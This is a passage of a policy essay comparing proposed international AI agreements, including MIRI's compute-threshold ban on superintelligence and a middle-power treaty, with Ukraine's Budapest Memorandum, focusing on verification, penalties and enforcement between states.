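Governments have so far promised far less than any of this. Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this. Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower agreement in Lima in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it after the meeting.

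Because the Shenzhen understanding has no agreed text, nobody outside the talks can tell whether "involved" means choosing each target or approving a list of several hundred. The Budapest Memorandum gave Ukraine six written paragraphs to cite when Russia violated it. The Shenzhen understanding is closer to the American negotiators' oral promise to respond to Russian violations. The extent of that promise is still in dispute thirty years later. The understanding would also do little for a third country, because generals could use AI to plan an invasion without violating it, as long as they approved the plan themselves.

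### Promising not to build superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable, potentially for decades. The paper acknowledges that the political will for this does not yet exist.

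Their agreement would ban the training of any model that needs more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training that used between 10^22 and 10^24 would require approval and monitoring, and anything smaller would be unrestricted. The ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that used about 4 × 10^24. Members would keep the AI they already had. The coalition could also offer new members security and access to computing for permitted uses.

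Inspectors would enforce the limits by controlling chips. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use and intelligence, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to those sites.

The agreement would also restrict research, because better methods let people train the same model with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take less than 10^22 after a little over four years, few enough that anyone could train it without approval. To enforce the restriction, the coalition would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think only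 thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, which makes enforcement more feasible than it sounds.

If a state still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project. These responses matter most for a comparison with Ukraine, because the Budapest Memorandum lacked one that Russia feared. Better verification would not have saved the memorandum, since the presence of Russian troops in Crimea was obvious without inspectors.

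MIRI's agreement would probably be much better at punishing small states than at punishing the United States and China. Those two would be the first members of the council that runs it, and neither is likely to vote for sanctions on itself. If one cheated, the other would have to stop it. Small states are already in a similar position under the NPT, which also relies on powerful states to restrain themselves while they police everyone else.

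Cheating might still be less tempting than it was for Russia if governments share MIRI's view of superintelligence, because they would expect building it to kill everyone, including themselves. But a government that believed it could control superintelligence would have an enormous reason to cheat. How well the agreement held could therefore depend as much on what leaders believed about the technology as on the penalties.

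The proposed middle-power treaty could take effect without the superpowers, once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. On rough current figures, the European Union and India together could meet both conditions. Their coalition would include the Dutch makers of chipmaking machines but not the chip factories of Taiwan and South Korea, so it could still lack much of the leverage it needed.

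Members would agree in advance which research was forbidden and the penalty for each breach. The penalties would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. All members would impose them together, so that the target could not easily retaliate against one country at a time. In extreme cases, the treaty would let members treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and use force in self-defence.

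| | Budapest Memorandum | MIRI's agreement | Middle-power treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | Fuel, debt relief and aid, mostly under a separate deal | Continued use of existing AI, security, and computing for permitted uses | Trade in AI products with other members |
| Verification | Monitoring of the warheads' removal | Chip tracking, inspections and interviews with researchers | A similar system |
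| Response to a breach | Consultations, with no deadline or penalty | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Penalties agreed in advance, rising to isolation and possibly force |
| Who could obstruct the response | Russia, by staying away or using its Security Council veto | The United States or China | Members that refuse to pay the cost |

The fixed penalties would fill the largest gap in the Budapest Memorandum. A government considering a breach would know what to expect, and members would have less room to do as little as governments did in 2014. But members would have to cut off trade with the United States or China, which many of them rely on for markets or protection. The plan's supporters also accept that a superpower that thought superintelligence was close might tolerate complete isolation to get it. The right to use force would be even harder to invoke, because few middle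 powers could attack a superpower's data centres and survive the response.

### Testing the parallel with Ukraine

Ukraine could not take its warheads back after they left for Russia, and replacing them would have required factories it never had. A country that forgoes frontier AI usually keeps its engineers, its power stations and perhaps its chips, so it can start again if others break their promises. For a small state, this is a safeguard that Ukraine lacked, but Scher and colleagues treat it as a danger because a member could leave their proposed agreement and quickly resume training.

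The insurance loses value if other countries keep developing AI. If the computing needed for a given result falls to a third every year, a country that resumed after three years with its old methods would need about 27 times as much as a rival. Published research and downloadable models would close part of that gap. The country would be safest if everyone stopped at the same time, and in most danger if it stopped alone while a rival secretly continued.

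Verifying that a state has given up AI is also harder than verifying that it has given up warheads. Ukraine, Russia and the United States could count the warheads as they left. Inspectors can count chips in much the same way, because advanced chips come from a few factories and large data centres use a lot of power. But a thief can copy a finished model onto a few disks. The R Street Institute similarly argues, in discussing the June order, that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints.

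AI models are easy to copy, which makes a promise not to build them less reliable but a promise to share them more reliable. Washington could suspend Fable 5 because the model ran on computers that Anthropic could switch off. No government can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. An ally should therefore prefer a weaker model on its own computers to a promise of continued access to a better one, at least for services it must keep running.

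The most serious difference between Ukraine's case and an AI agreement is what happens after a promise is broken. Russia broke its word in 2014 and 2022, but other states could still arm Ukraine and freeze Russian reserves, and Ukraine's army could still fight. Those responses came late, but they kept the country independent. Patell and Guest warn that a state with a decisive advantage in AI might no longer care about sanctions or its reputation, because other states would have no later chance to punish it. If they are right, even an excellent treaty could fail and leave other states no chance to recover.

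They also suggest, more hopefully, that the advantage might be temporary. A promise of restraint would then have to last only until other countries caught up, perhaps a few years, while Ukraine needed Russia's promise to hold indefinitely. Either way, smaller states have a reason to negotiate early. The United States still needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips, so its allies can ask for notice, consultation and penalties while withholding those supplies would still hurt it.
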